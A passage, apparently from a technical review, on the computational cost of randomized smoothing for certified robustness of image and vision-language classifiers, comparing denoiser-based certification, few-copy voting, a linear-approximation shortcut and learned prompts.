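The denoiser that makes the certificates useful takes far more computation. Choi and colleagues needed about four minutes to process 10,000 copies of each image on four A100 GPUs, or about 33 hours for a test set of 500 images. Adapting the system to ImageNet took another 50 minutes, after they had generated 1,000 pictures at about two minutes each on one GPU. A new list of classes requires adapting the system again, which changes the image vectors and invalidates any cached ones. Without adaptation the cache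 would remain valid, but the system would lose the 4.6 points of certified accuracy that adaptation added on ImageNet.

Smoothing can use fewer copies if the user gives up the certificate. Choi and colleagues' system classifies an image from 100 copies in 1.4 seconds. Xia and colleagues use eight copies with their smoothed encoder in LLaVA, which raises the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. A majority vote over eight copies cannot give a certificate at 99.9% confidence. Even if all eight agreed, the lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes would be only 0.42, and a certificate needs more than 0.5.

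Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid the repeated passes altogether. They use a linear approximation of the network to estimate how noise would spread its scores, then draw the votes from a distribution fitted to that estimate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet this made certification almost ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but the linear approximation assumes small noise, and at σ = 0.25 the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a length of about 97. The confidence bound accounts for chance in drawing the votes but not for error in the approximation, so these certificates are less secure than those from actual noisy copies.

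Another way to reduce computation is to make the classifier more accurate under noise without a large denoiser. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which learns text prompts that keep medical image-text models accurate at several noise levels with much less computation. Prompts may help more here than against PGD because random noise, like words written in the picture, probably shifts the image vectors in a partly predictable direction.
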